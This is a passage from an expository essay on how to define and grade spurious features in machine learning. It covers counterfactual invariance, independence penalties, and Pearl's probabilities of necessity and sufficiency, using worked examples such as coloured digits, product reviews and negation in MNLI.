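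*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains this pattern with a graph in which the suppressor and the label both influence another feature. The suppressor and the label are independent, but become dependent once that feature is known. The conditional-independence definition handles this case well because X₁ adds information about the label beyond what X₂ provides, and so is not spurious.

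In the full example, the correlation between Y and Z varies between environments. Suppose a team fits linear rules in an environment where that correlation is 0.9 and then uses them in one where it is 0.

| Rule | Error where the correlation is 0.9 | Error where the correlation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 0.26 | 1.74 |
| X₂ alone | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| X₁ and X₂ with separate weights | 0.15 | 0.32 |
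| X₁ + X₂ with one shared weight | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Always predict the average | 1.00 | 1.00 |

X₁ alone is the better single feature in the first environment, but in the second it predicts worse than using no feature. The rule with separate weights does slightly better than the shared weight in the first environment because it also uses the correlation between Y and Z. Only the sum gives a stable rule. The same features can therefore give a stable or unstable rule, depending on how a model combines them. Bounos and colleagues look for stable combinations using an independence condition on the extracted features.

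Suppressors also make it harder to check what a model relies on. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, assign importance to suppressors. An auditor who sees a large score for age might conclude that the model has learned a spurious link between age and disease, when the model is only using age to correct the blood pressure reading.

But a suppressor can be spurious too. In one variant of the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) made a digit green if the noise had flipped its label and red otherwise, then switched the colour with the usual probabilities. If the two shapes are equally common, colour alone carries no information about the label. Once the shape is known, colour is as informative as in the original version. In the first training environment, a red digit of shape 1 has label 1 with probability 96.4%, and a green one with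 probability 25%. In the test environment, these two probabilities are swapped. ERM got about 70% of the test digits wrong and IRM about 45%, which is hardly better than guessing.

In training, this colour and the harmless X₁ both add information beyond the core features, so neither is spurious under the conditional-independence definition. But X₁'s relation to the nuisance in X₂ stays the same across environments, while the colour's relation to the noise reverses.

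## Is a feature spurious if changing it alone should change nothing?

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a digit's colour is to repaint the digit and see if the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of check into a definition. Let Z be an aspect of the input that should not matter, called a nuisance, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

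f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases with a total probability of zero. In the first training environment of the coloured digits, the most accurate rule fails this test, because repainting a digit changes its prediction. The shape rule passes.

A model violates this definition only if it responds to Z, however strongly Z correlates with the label in the data. The analyst also has to choose Z. In Kamath and colleagues' setup, where the label causes both shape and colour, someone could choose shape as Z, and a rule that predicts the label from colour would then satisfy the definition. A model that gives every input the same answer satisfies it for any choice of Z.

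The idea comes from work on discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In one of the paper's examples, group membership A affects a measurement X through the equation X = αA + e, where e stands for everything else about the person. If α is 2, someone with A = 1 and X = 7 would have had X = 5 with A = 0. Since e is 5 in both cases, a model that uses only e is fair by this definition. But calculating e requires knowing the equation, and nobody has one for a photograph or a film review.

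### Three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to each part's causal links with Z and the label Y, which avoids listing every property of a text. They do this for both causal and anticausal prediction.

In their causal example, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. The nuisance is sentiment, and the prediction should not change when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". In their anticausal example, a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text. The reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the text, so the label causes the text. The nuisance is the film's genre, and replacing Adam Sandler, known for comedies, with Hugh Grant, known for romances, should not change the prediction.

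The table shows what each part might contain.

| | Predicting helpful votes | Predicting star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Text → label | Label → text |
| Nuisance Z | Sentiment | Genre |
| Part that Z does not affect | Clear writing | "I loved it" |
| Part with no causal link to the label | "Great!" | The actors' names |
| Part with causal links to both | Details of a defect, which an angry customer describes and readers value | "Hilarious", which is praise for a comedy |

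An invariant model can use only the part of the review that Z does not affect. It has to ignore details about the defect to the extent that they result from the customer's anger, even though they make the review more helpful.

Swapping two actors' names only approximates the counterfactual X(z). If the film had been a romance, the reviewer would have written about different scenes and perhaps used different adjectives, and X(z) includes all of these changes.

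Veitch and colleagues call the association between a text X and its label Y purely spurious if Y is independent of X given Z and the part of X that Z does not affect. For reviews, this means that once you know how clearly a review is written and whether it is positive, the rest of the text does not help you predict its helpfulness. The word "Great!" then predicts votes only because it indicates the sentiment. If readers value the angry customer's details, the association is not purely spurious.

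### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Nobody can observe both versions of the same review, one from a happy customer and one from the same customer in a bad mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for signs of invariance that ordinary data can show. They proved that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies the following conditions, which they call signatures:

- If the label causes the text, the model's output is independent of Z given Y.
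- If the text causes the label, and Z and Y share a common cause but selection plays no role, the output is independent of Z.
- If the text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and Z and Y correlate only through selection, the output is independent of Z given Y.

In the star-rating example, reviewers who give five stars write "I loved it" equally often about comedies and romances. An output based on such phrases is therefore independent of genre among five-star reviews. It may still differ between genres overall if one genre receives more five-star reviews.

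The two kinds of independence usually conflict. Suppose half the labels are 1, Z matches the label 80% of the time, and a model is right 90% of the time whatever the values of Y and Z. Its output is then independent of Z given Y. When Z is 1, the label is 1 in 80% of cases, so the model outputs 1 with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

When Z is 0, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A test for plain independence would reject this model. It would also reject a perfect model, which would output 1 in 20% of cases when Z is 0 and 80% otherwise. No model that outputs 1 equally often for both values of Z can be right more than 70% of the time on these data.

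The conflict can also go the other way. Suppose half of all product reviews are well written and half are about popular products, independently of how well they are written. Reviews of popular products are always positive, and the others are always negative. Readers also vote more generously on reviews of popular products, so popularity is a common cause of sentiment and votes.

| | Positive review | Negative review |
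|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90% voted helpful | 60% voted helpful |
| Badly written | 40% voted helpful | 10% voted helpful |

A model that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review is well written gives that prediction for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 69% of the positive ones and 86% of the negative ones. The rate is higher for negative reviews because they lack the advantage of a popular product, so the helpful ones are more often well written. Requiring the prediction to be independent of sentiment given Y would penalize this model even though it ignores sentiment.

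### Will an invariant model work on new data?

Invariance would be of little use to a designer if the resulting model did not carry over to other data. Veitch and colleagues consider domains (environments, in the terms used so far) that share the same causal graph and the same proportions of labels. The domains may differ in how common each value of the confounder is, or in how selection works. The most accurate invariant model in one domain is then also the most accurate invariant model in the others if one of these conditions holds:

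- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and there is selection but no confounding.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, there is confounding but no selection, and the text and the confounder make separate contributions to the label that add up.

In the anticausal case, which is the simplest, the model uses only the part of the text that genre does not affect. The proportions of the ratings and the way that part depends on the rating both stay the same, so the model's accuracy cannot change. If the proportions did change, the guarantee would not apply. The requirement that contributions add up excludes cases like the staircase lamp with a hidden switch.

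The result compares invariant models only with each other. A model is minimax optimal if no model of any kind has a lower worst-case error across the domains. In the anticausal case, the best invariant model is minimax optimal if the association is purely spurious and the domains include one where Z and Y are independent. In that domain, the rest of the text adds no information about the label, so no model can do better than the best invariant one. Since the invariant model has the same error in every domain, no other model can have a lower worst-case error. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, similarly defend counterfactual fairness by showing that, under plausible conditions, it gives the most accurate predictions in an unbiased population.

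Without a purely spurious association, invariance may discard information that is useful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues show this with an input that is 1 only if Y and Z are both 1. For example, suppose Y is 1 if an owl is calling in a forest and Z is 1 if a microphone is switched on, so the recording contains a call only if both are 1. Switching the microphone off removes the call from the recording, so a model that is invariant to the microphone must give the same prediction with and without a recorded call. But in every forest, a recorded call proves that an owl is there.

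Suppose owls call half the time, and in every forest the microphone is on for at least half of their calls. A model that always predicts 50% has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 100% after a recorded call and 50% otherwise has an error of at most 0.19 in any of these forests. The first model is invariant, but it is not minimax optimal here. A designer should want a model that uses the recordings, even though its output then depends on whether the microphone is on, which has nothing to do with owls.

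*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) calculates how much accuracy a model loses, compared with an unrestricted model, when its predictions must be invariant. Under its assumptions, the best perfectly fair prediction for a person is an average of the unrestricted predictions for that person and all of their counterfactual versions. The loss depends mainly on how strongly the label depends on the protected attribute.

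### Experiments with text

Veitch and colleagues train models without counterfactual examples by adding a penalty to the ordinary training error. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between values of Z, and the conditional penalty measures the same difference within each label. A reward model scores answers during the training of a chatbot, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the marginal type of penalty to make such a model ignore an answer's length.

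Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon product reviews. In one experiment, they added one of two meaningless endings to common words and made the choice of ending correlate with the label. They could then swap the endings knowing that nothing else had changed. They also created test sets in which the correlation between Z and the label differed from the one in training.

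The penalty that matched the causal structure made the models less sensitive to the swaps and more accurate when the correlation changed. The wrong penalty did not provide the same protection.

They also used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like those in SNLI but from several genres. Its contradictions often contain words such as "not", so they used Z to record whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, which makes the task anticausal. As the theory predicts, only the conditional penalty helped on the groups of examples where the model did worst.

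### No single penalty suits every dataset

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the argument to inputs with several nuisances. They distinguish four ways a nuisance can relate to the label: it can be independent of the label, be an effect of it, share a common cause with it, or correlate with it through selection. In their main causal graph, the core features are independent of a nuisance that shares a common cause with the label, but become dependent on it once the label is known. If the nuisance is an effect of the label or correlates with it through selection, the core features are independent of the nuisance only given the label.

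Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence condition is valid for all four relations. Any method that always enforces the same condition will therefore produce a model with unstable error on some dataset, even if that dataset has only one nuisance. This helps explain why methods that did well on one benchmark often did poorly on another.

They tested the effect of the wrong condition using photographs of toys in which the lighting depends on the kind of toy. Each model had to recognize toys in an environment absent from its training data.

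| The output should be independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The environments contained different toys, so the core features differed between them, and only the last condition was correct. Independence within each label would have been enough if the toys had been the same in every environment. When Kaur and colleagues increased the weight of an incorrect penalty, accuracy fell below 40%.

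On the coloured digits, Kaur and colleagues' method reached 70.4%, compared with 50.0% for IRM and 30.9% for ordinary training. The comparison favours their method because it received the colour of each digit as well as the environment. They also used data from the test distribution to choose the settings for all the methods. In general, a person has to specify how a nuisance relates to the label, though in some special cases this can be inferred from the data.

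Sometimes neither plain independence nor independence given the label is the right requirement. Suppose each digit's colour is set to match its shape, rather than its label, 90% of the time. A model that outputs the shape then outputs 1 for 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones. Among digits with label 1, it outputs 1 for 96% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. Both independence penalties would count against this model, even though changing a digit's colour never changes its output. The conditions of Veitch and colleagues don't apply here because the shape causes the nuisance, which is colour.

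Fawkes and Evans (2023) give a more general rule in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. An invariant model's output is independent of Z given any set of variables that accounts for all the non-causal association between Z and the output. In this example, the shape is such a set, and the condition holds trivially because the shape determines the output.

### Independent but not invariant

A model that violates the right independence condition cannot be invariant. But Fawkes and Evans show that a model can satisfy the condition and still respond to Z in every case.

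Let Z be the position of the downstairs switch for the staircase lamp, and let a model output 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. If the upstairs switch is up half the time at random, the output is independent of Z, although flipping the downstairs switch always changes it. If someone disconnects the downstairs switch and the lamp is still lit half the time, the output is invariant to that switch, but the data on Z and the output look the same as before. From these data alone, the share of cases in which flipping the switch makes no difference could be anything from 0% to 100%.

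Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on the share of cases in which changing Z leaves the output the same. Other information can help a little. For example, if a model outputs 1 in only 10% of cases for either value of Z, changing Z can alter the output in at most 20% of cases. This limit comes from how rarely the model outputs 1, not from the independence.

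They also prove that when all the variables are discrete, invariant functions in almost every causal model cannot use any effects of Z. If Z affects every input variable, the only invariant functions are then constant. This would be a problem for image classifiers, since repainting a digit changes all of its coloured pixels. However, "almost every" refers to causal models with arbitrary probabilities, and painting is not arbitrary. It changes the colour of the pixels but keeps the outline, so a function of the outline is invariant even though it is computed from pixels that Z affects.

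Fawkes and Evans give a similar exception. Suppose X is 0 or 1 at random when Z is 0, and 2 or 3 at random when Z is 1. Z affects X, but not whether X is odd. The theorem seems most worrying when X has no such unaffected property, for example if someone's social background affects everything on a loan application in complicated ways.

The same issue caused a dispute in the fairness literature. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, the requirement that decisions be independent of group membership, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replied that for any predictor with parity, an adversary can describe a world that fits the data but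 in which the predictor is unfair to individuals. The lamp example supports Silva's reply, because groups can have equal rates even if every person's outcome would change with their group.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) later proves that, in anticausal prediction, independence given the label is sufficient to remove the unwanted effects of the nuisance variables on a model's output. This need not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because the effects in the theorem are differences between probabilities, and opposite changes in individual cases can cancel. For example, flipping the downstairs switch turns the lamp on in half the cases and off in the other half, so its effect on the probability of light is zero.

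The definitions can also differ in what they hold fixed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes that the random influences on a person's data are drawn afresh in the counterfactual. For example, a noisy neighbour who disturbed a pupil's homework might not do so in the counterfactual. Under the paper's causal model, counterfactual fairness then reduces to parity among people who share the same underlying context. This makes fairness easier to check, but it compares probabilities for similar people rather than two versions of the same person. That may be enough for a designer who cares about average accuracy, but it guarantees less to someone who wants to know whether a different name would have changed their own result.

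### Making the missing examples

If ordinary data cannot establish invariance, a team can try to obtain the counterfactual examples directly. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, suggest measuring the same thing under two conditions, such as X-raying one patient on two machines. They prove that if environments differ only in variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly, the model with the lowest worst-case error makes the same prediction for both measurements. Their method trains a model as usual but also requires its two predictions to match for each pair in a small set.

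For a linear model, one perfect pair can remove one spurious feature. Suppose the rule is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and the two examples in a pair have the same X₁ but values of X₂ that differ by 2. Their predictions match only if 2w₂ = 0, so the model must ignore X₂. Real pairs are less exact. If X₁ also differs by 0.1, perhaps because the patient moved, the condition becomes 0.1w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, or w₂ = −0.05w₁, and a little of X₂ remains in the rule. Bai and colleagues prove a limit on the error in a new environment that depends on the training error and on the variety and quality of the pairs.

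The method still requires someone to know which differences should not matter. Bai and colleagues accept that an expert may be unable to name the spurious features, but it must be safe to assume that two microscopes differ only in irrelevant ways. They think the problem is probably infeasible without such knowledge, because nothing separates the stable features from the spurious ones.

Another option is to generate examples. *UNMASK* uses language models to edit texts, but first screens the features with ordinary data. It takes texts that contain a feature but don't have the true label it suggests, and checks whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often than when the feature is absent. This screening is close to a test of independence given the label, and it leaves fewer features that need edited texts.

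Generated medical images are harder to interpret, because the edit may change more than the intended variable. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) creates versions of patients' scans with a different recorded sex. These edits can also alter anatomy or traces of how the hospital took the image. A changed prediction therefore shows that the model is sensitive to something associated with sex, but doesn't identify what that is. The generated images matched real changes in the data more consistently than simple changes of brightness or contrast did. The paper still advises against using them to predict performance in arbitrary new conditions.

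### Who decides what should not matter?

An unchanged output is harder to define for chatbots. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, and an answer about a woman may need different pronouns. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore require only that the substance, assumptions and tone stay similar when the race or gender in a request changes. They built about 2,500 pairs of such requests and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer.

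One experiment started with a small language model trained on conversations that mentioned no people. Its answers were largely invariant to race and gender but not very helpful. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning to give answers that a reward model scored highly. Its answers improved but also became more dependent on race and gender, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the request mentioned a white person or a man.

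Demir and colleagues tried four ways of encouraging invariance during this training. All four slowed the growth of the bias but did not prevent it. The most literal method pushed the model to choose the same next word for both versions of a request. It did well on tests with fixed answer options but much worse on free text, where the model inserted short remarks about race or gender into otherwise similar answers. The best method swapped words such as "she" and "he", then scored both sets of answers under the same request. This cancelled out the reward model's preference for one version of the request.

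All of this depends on how the pairs are labelled for whether race or gender is irrelevant. A question about pregnancy may need a different answer for a man than for a woman, while a request for help with a cover letter should usually get the same answer. Demir and colleagues also have a category for pairs where either the same answer or a different one is acceptable. They call the judgements behind their labels contestable, and plan to release the pairs but not the evaluation rubrics so that others do not treat those judgements as the truth.

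## Can a feature be partly spurious?

Some features, such as the word "don't", are hard to label as either spurious or not spurious. In an inference task like SNLI, "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" does not. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "don't" will make mistakes, and so will a model that ignores the word. He He (2022) uses these sentences in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* to illustrate a feature that a model needs but should not rely on alone. Stripes are a visual example, because they can belong to a zebra or a pedestrian crossing.

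### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

*Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) defined two quantities that describe such cases by degree. Let the feature X and the label Y each be 0 or 1, and let Y(x) be the label the same example would have had if X had been x.

- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among examples with both the feature and the label, it is the share that would lose the label without the feature.
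- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among examples with neither, it is the share that would gain the label if someone added the feature.

Oxygen is necessary for a fire in a room but rarely sufficient. The reverse is true in Pearl's firing squad example, where two accurate riflemen shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal. Either shot is sufficient to kill him, but neither is necessary, because the other shot would have killed him anyway.

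Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs of sentences like the ones about dogs and cats, and Y is 1 if the second sentence contradicts the first.

| | With "don't" | Without "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject (dogs, dogs) | 30 contradictions | 10 entailments |
| Different subjects (dogs, cats) | 10 neutral | 50 neutral |

Thirty pairs have both "don't" and the label "contradiction". Removing the word turns all of them into entailments, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 100%. Sixty pairs have neither, and adding "don't" creates a contradiction only in the 10 whose two sentences have the same subject. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is therefore 10/60, or 17%.

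Pearl also defines the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) as the share of all examples that would have the label if the feature were present and would not have it if the feature were absent. PNS is 40% here because 40 of the 100 pairs have the same subject.

### Adding a dog's face

Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, apply these probabilities to the features that a neural network extracts from its input. They assume that the image causes its label. A feature is then non-spurious to the extent that it is a sufficient cause of the label. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog will lead annotators to label it "dog", but adding grass will not.

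Wang and Jordan use the probability of necessity (PN) to measure a separate quality, efficiency. The combined feature "dog face and four legs" is inefficient, because erasing one leg removes the combination but leaves a dog in the picture.

Another version of the measure assesses one feature while holding the others fixed. If a network extracts a useful feature and a slightly noisy copy of it, the two score well together, but the copy scores badly under this version because changing it alone does not affect the label. This version resembles the conditional-independence definition but uses interventions instead of observed correlations.

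An intervention on a feature can be ambiguous. In the longer version of *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan point out that one can remove a dog's face by erasing the dog or by turning its head away. They therefore average over the possible changes to the pixels. From ordinary data they calculate only a lower limit:

PNS ≥ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)),

where "do" marks an intervention. In the table, adding "don't" to every pair would produce 40% contradictions and removing it everywhere would produce none, so the limit is 40%, which is also the true value. The two always match if adding the feature never removes the label, a condition called monotonicity.

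Unlike the stability definition, this approach needs only one dataset, but its other requirements are demanding. The common cause that makes pixels correlate, such as the design of the picture, must be recoverable from the image, and the feature must vary freely for any given design. Whole photographs don't meet these conditions because their pixels are so closely related that most combinations of pixel values never occur. Wang and Jordan therefore restrict the calculation to features that depend on a limited set of pixels. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) uses a similar lower limit to favour text features with a high PNS.

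### Directors' names and negation

Joshi and colleagues use the probability of sufficiency (PS) to measure how spurious a feature is. They define a feature's spuriousness for a label as 1 − PS, averaged over the contexts in which the feature could appear. In the table, "don't" has a spuriousness of 83%.

They then use PN to separate two kinds of spurious feature. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other director's name, so the name is neither necessary nor sufficient and its spuriousness is 100%. In their negation example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary. It is not sufficient, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict the sentence they are paired with.

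A model should ignore the name, so counterfactual invariance is a suitable goal for the name, but it would be the wrong goal for "not". The view that all single-word correlations are spurious also misses this difference, because it groups the two words together.

A word can also correlate with the label for two reasons at once. "Not" correlates with the contradiction label both because of its meaning and because the crowd workers tended to use it when writing contradictions.

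To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (most words in the second sentence also occur in the first) and 0 for punctuation. With 20 examples, an estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the first two values are clearly different from the third but not from each other. These estimates measure necessity, but the grade depends on sufficiency.

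### Experiments on the two kinds of feature

Joshi and colleagues used the sentence pairs in MNLI to test whether irrelevant and necessary features need different treatment. For the irrelevant feature, they added or deleted "!!" at the end of the second sentence until 25% of the examples had it and 90% of those were labeled neutral. The main necessary feature was lexical overlap.

They first trained two language models, from 2018 and 2019, on MNLI and measured how much each relied on word overlap. One test used HANS, a challenge set in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, whether or not the first entails the second. The other used MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence occur in the first.

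| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

A researcher with only the HANS results would conclude that RoBERTa-large depends heavily on overlap, while the MNLI results suggest that it hardly does. The difficult HANS examples involve passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") and words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. The score of 56.2% therefore reflects both a reliance on overlap and a weakness with unfamiliar grammar. These two causes are hard to separate when the feature is necessary. A tester can swap a director's name and expect the same answer, but testing overlap means keeping the feature and changing the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties.

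In the next experiment, Joshi and colleagues selected examples so that every label was equally common within each group, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. When the feature was "!!", accuracy was similar in both groups. For overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

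Their explanation is that the groups require different knowledge. Judging a high-overlap pair may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while judging a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. I think this is right, but it limits what the experiment can show. A model that has seen only high-overlap pairs has had little chance to learn to use overlap as a clue, so its failure on low-overlap pairs is mainly evidence that the groups pose different problems.

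They also tried to remove each feature from the network's internal representation. Their method trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, classifiers were much worse at detecting overlap, but accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had also dropped sharply. Removing "!!" did little harm to accuracy. Removing negation had an intermediate effect, with accuracy holding up much better than for overlap before falling suddenly.

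Finally, they measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature after various kinds of training against spurious correlations. Overlap stayed as easy to recover or became slightly easier. This makes sense if the network has learned combinations such as "not good", from which one can still tell that "not" is present.

"!!" was expected to become harder to recover, but whether it did depended on the method. Its recoverability score was 47.6 after ordinary training and 10.2 after training on balanced data. Another method reduced it to 14.7, but two more left it at 42.9 and 48.5. The evidence that irrelevant features fade from the representation is therefore weaker than the evidence that necessary ones remain.

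### When the formula and the idea disagree

One of the artificial tasks from the same study shows a problem with the definition. Each input is a sequence of ten integers. The label is 1 if either the first two integers are identical or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. Joshi and colleagues treat the 2 as a necessary but spurious feature.

Their formula, however, gives a spuriousness of zero. A sequence with label 0 and no 2 must begin with two different integers. Putting a 2 in a later position always changes its label to 1, so PS is 100%.

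The formula gives this result because PS covers only examples that initially lack the label. If half of all sequences begin with identical integers, adding a 2 to a random sequence produces label 1 only half the time. That figure seems closer to what people mean when they call a feature insufficient.

The grade for "don't" also depends partly on the dataset. If we delete the 60 neutral pairs from the table, PS rises from 17% to 100% and spuriousness falls from 83% to zero, although the word's meaning hasn't changed.

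### The grade depends on replacements that nobody observed

The values also depend on the choice of edits. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues list four edits to the second sentence. Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" removes the entailment, but changing "The actor" to "An actor" does not. If these four edits were equally likely, PN would be 75%. If the edits only replaced words with synonyms, PN would be close to zero.

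Additions raise the same difficulty. He's slides list several rewrites of "I love dogs". "I don't love dogs" contradicts the original, but "I don't fear dogs" counts as an entailment. Whether adding "don't" is sufficient to create a contradiction depends on what else the editor may change. Unrestricted edits can even strengthen a correlation. In one collection of human edits that He describes, the share of contradictions among examples with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%.

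Someone also has to find out what label the edited example would have. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, prove that ordinary data on X and Y alone put no limits on PN or PS. If there is no confounding, they show that PS lies between

[P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 0 | X = 0)

and the smaller of 1 and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) / P(Y = 0 | X = 0).

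In the coloured digits, shape causes the label and agrees with it 75% of the time, so PS for shape lies between 67% and 100%, and both limits are possible. Under the original method of generating the data, changing the shape while keeping the random noise the same always changes the label, so PS is 100% and the spuriousness is zero.

If half the labels copy the shape and a coin toss decides the other half, shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time. But among digits with shape 0 and label 0, only two thirds of the labels would change if the shape did, so the spuriousness is 33%. Even an experiment that set the shapes at random could not distinguish the two recipes. In the version where the label causes the shape, changing the shape has no effect on the label, so the spuriousness is 100%. The same is true of fever as a sign of influenza.

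Under monotonicity, PS would equal its lower limit, but negation violates monotonicity because adding "not" creates some contradictions and removes others. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) obtains exact values by assuming either monotonicity or conditional independence, and acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) gives ranges instead, which partial causal knowledge can narrow.

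This obstacle is smaller for text than for medicine. A doctor cannot observe one patient both with and without an exposure, but an annotator can read and label two versions of a sentence. Labeling both versions is expensive, as Joshi and colleagues admit, and it works only if the text contains everything that determines the label. If a laboratory test supplies the label for an X-ray, for example, an annotator cannot tell what the test would have shown for an edited image.

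### Grading the correlation instead

A different approach is to divide up the correlation and leave the feature ungraded. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, define the spurious part as

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)),

the difference between observing the feature and adding it by intervention. In the table, 75% of the pairs with "don't" are contradictions, but adding "don't" to every pair would make only 40% of them contradictions. Without "don't" there are none, whether we observe its absence or remove it. The correlation of 75 percentage points therefore consists of 40 points that come from the meaning of the word and 35 that come from where the writers chose to use it.

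In the first training environment, the label is 1 for 90% of the red digits, but for only 50% of digits that someone has painted red at random. All of the correlation between colour and label is spurious in this case.

This measure separates the two sources of dependence that Joshi and colleagues describe but combine in their own grade. An experiment that adds or removes the feature at random is enough to estimate it, so it doesn't require the counterfactuals about individual examples. But it doesn't indicate whether a model needs the feature. Even if writers used "don't" at random and the spurious part were zero, a model that relied on the word alone would still misjudge the sentences about cats.

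Stability can also be a matter of degree. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) measures how much a model's sensitivity to a feature varies between environments, relative to the average sensitivity. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones. But a causal feature can also have a positive value if its distribution changes between environments, as when hospitals have different mixes of patients.

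### Where to draw the line

Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, a feature is free of spuriousness only if it is sufficient in every context. They admit this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any word. They suggest treating features with low spuriousness as non-spurious in practice, but don't say how low is low enough.

Grading spuriousness therefore turns much of the disagreement into one about where to set the threshold. If "don't" had appeared equally often with both kinds of subject in the 100 pairs, its spuriousness would have been 60% instead of 83%. With a threshold of 70%, the word would be acceptable in that dataset but spurious in the actual one.

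A high threshold does not solve the problem, because real causes can have a very low probability of sufficiency (PS). In Pearl's figures on children in southern Utah who lived through nuclear tests in neighbouring Nevada, leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 with high exposure to radiation and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If there was no confounding and radiation never prevented a death, the probability of necessity (PN) is about 38%, but PS is only 0.016%. The spuriousness of radiation as a predictor of death from leukaemia is then 99.98%, almost the same as for a director's name in a film review. PN distinguishes radiation from the director's name, so a designer needs both PN and PS, and still has to decide how high PN must be to keep a feature.

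## Where do the definitions disagree about the same feature?

Some disagreements about whether a feature is spurious, such as the shape of the coloured digits, would remain even with unlimited data. Arjovsky and colleagues generate the digits with the graph shape → label → colour, while Kamath and colleagues use shape ← label → colour. In both versions, half of the shapes and half of the labels are 1.

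Let s, y and c be the values of shape, label and colour, each 0 or 1. Let a(s, y) be 0.75 if the shape matches the label and 0.25 if it doesn't. Let b(c, y) be q if the colour matches the label and 1 − q if it doesn't, where q is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1 depending on the environment. If the shape comes first, each combination has probability

P(s) × P(y | s) × P(c | y) = ½ × a(s, y) × b(c, y).

If the label comes first, the probability is

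P(y) × P(s | y) × P(c | y) = ½ × a(s, y) × b(c, y).

The two products are equal for every combination and every q. The table gives their values for digits with label 1. The values for label 0 are the same, so each column adds up to 50%.

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | q = 0.9 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 33.75% | 30% | 3.75% |
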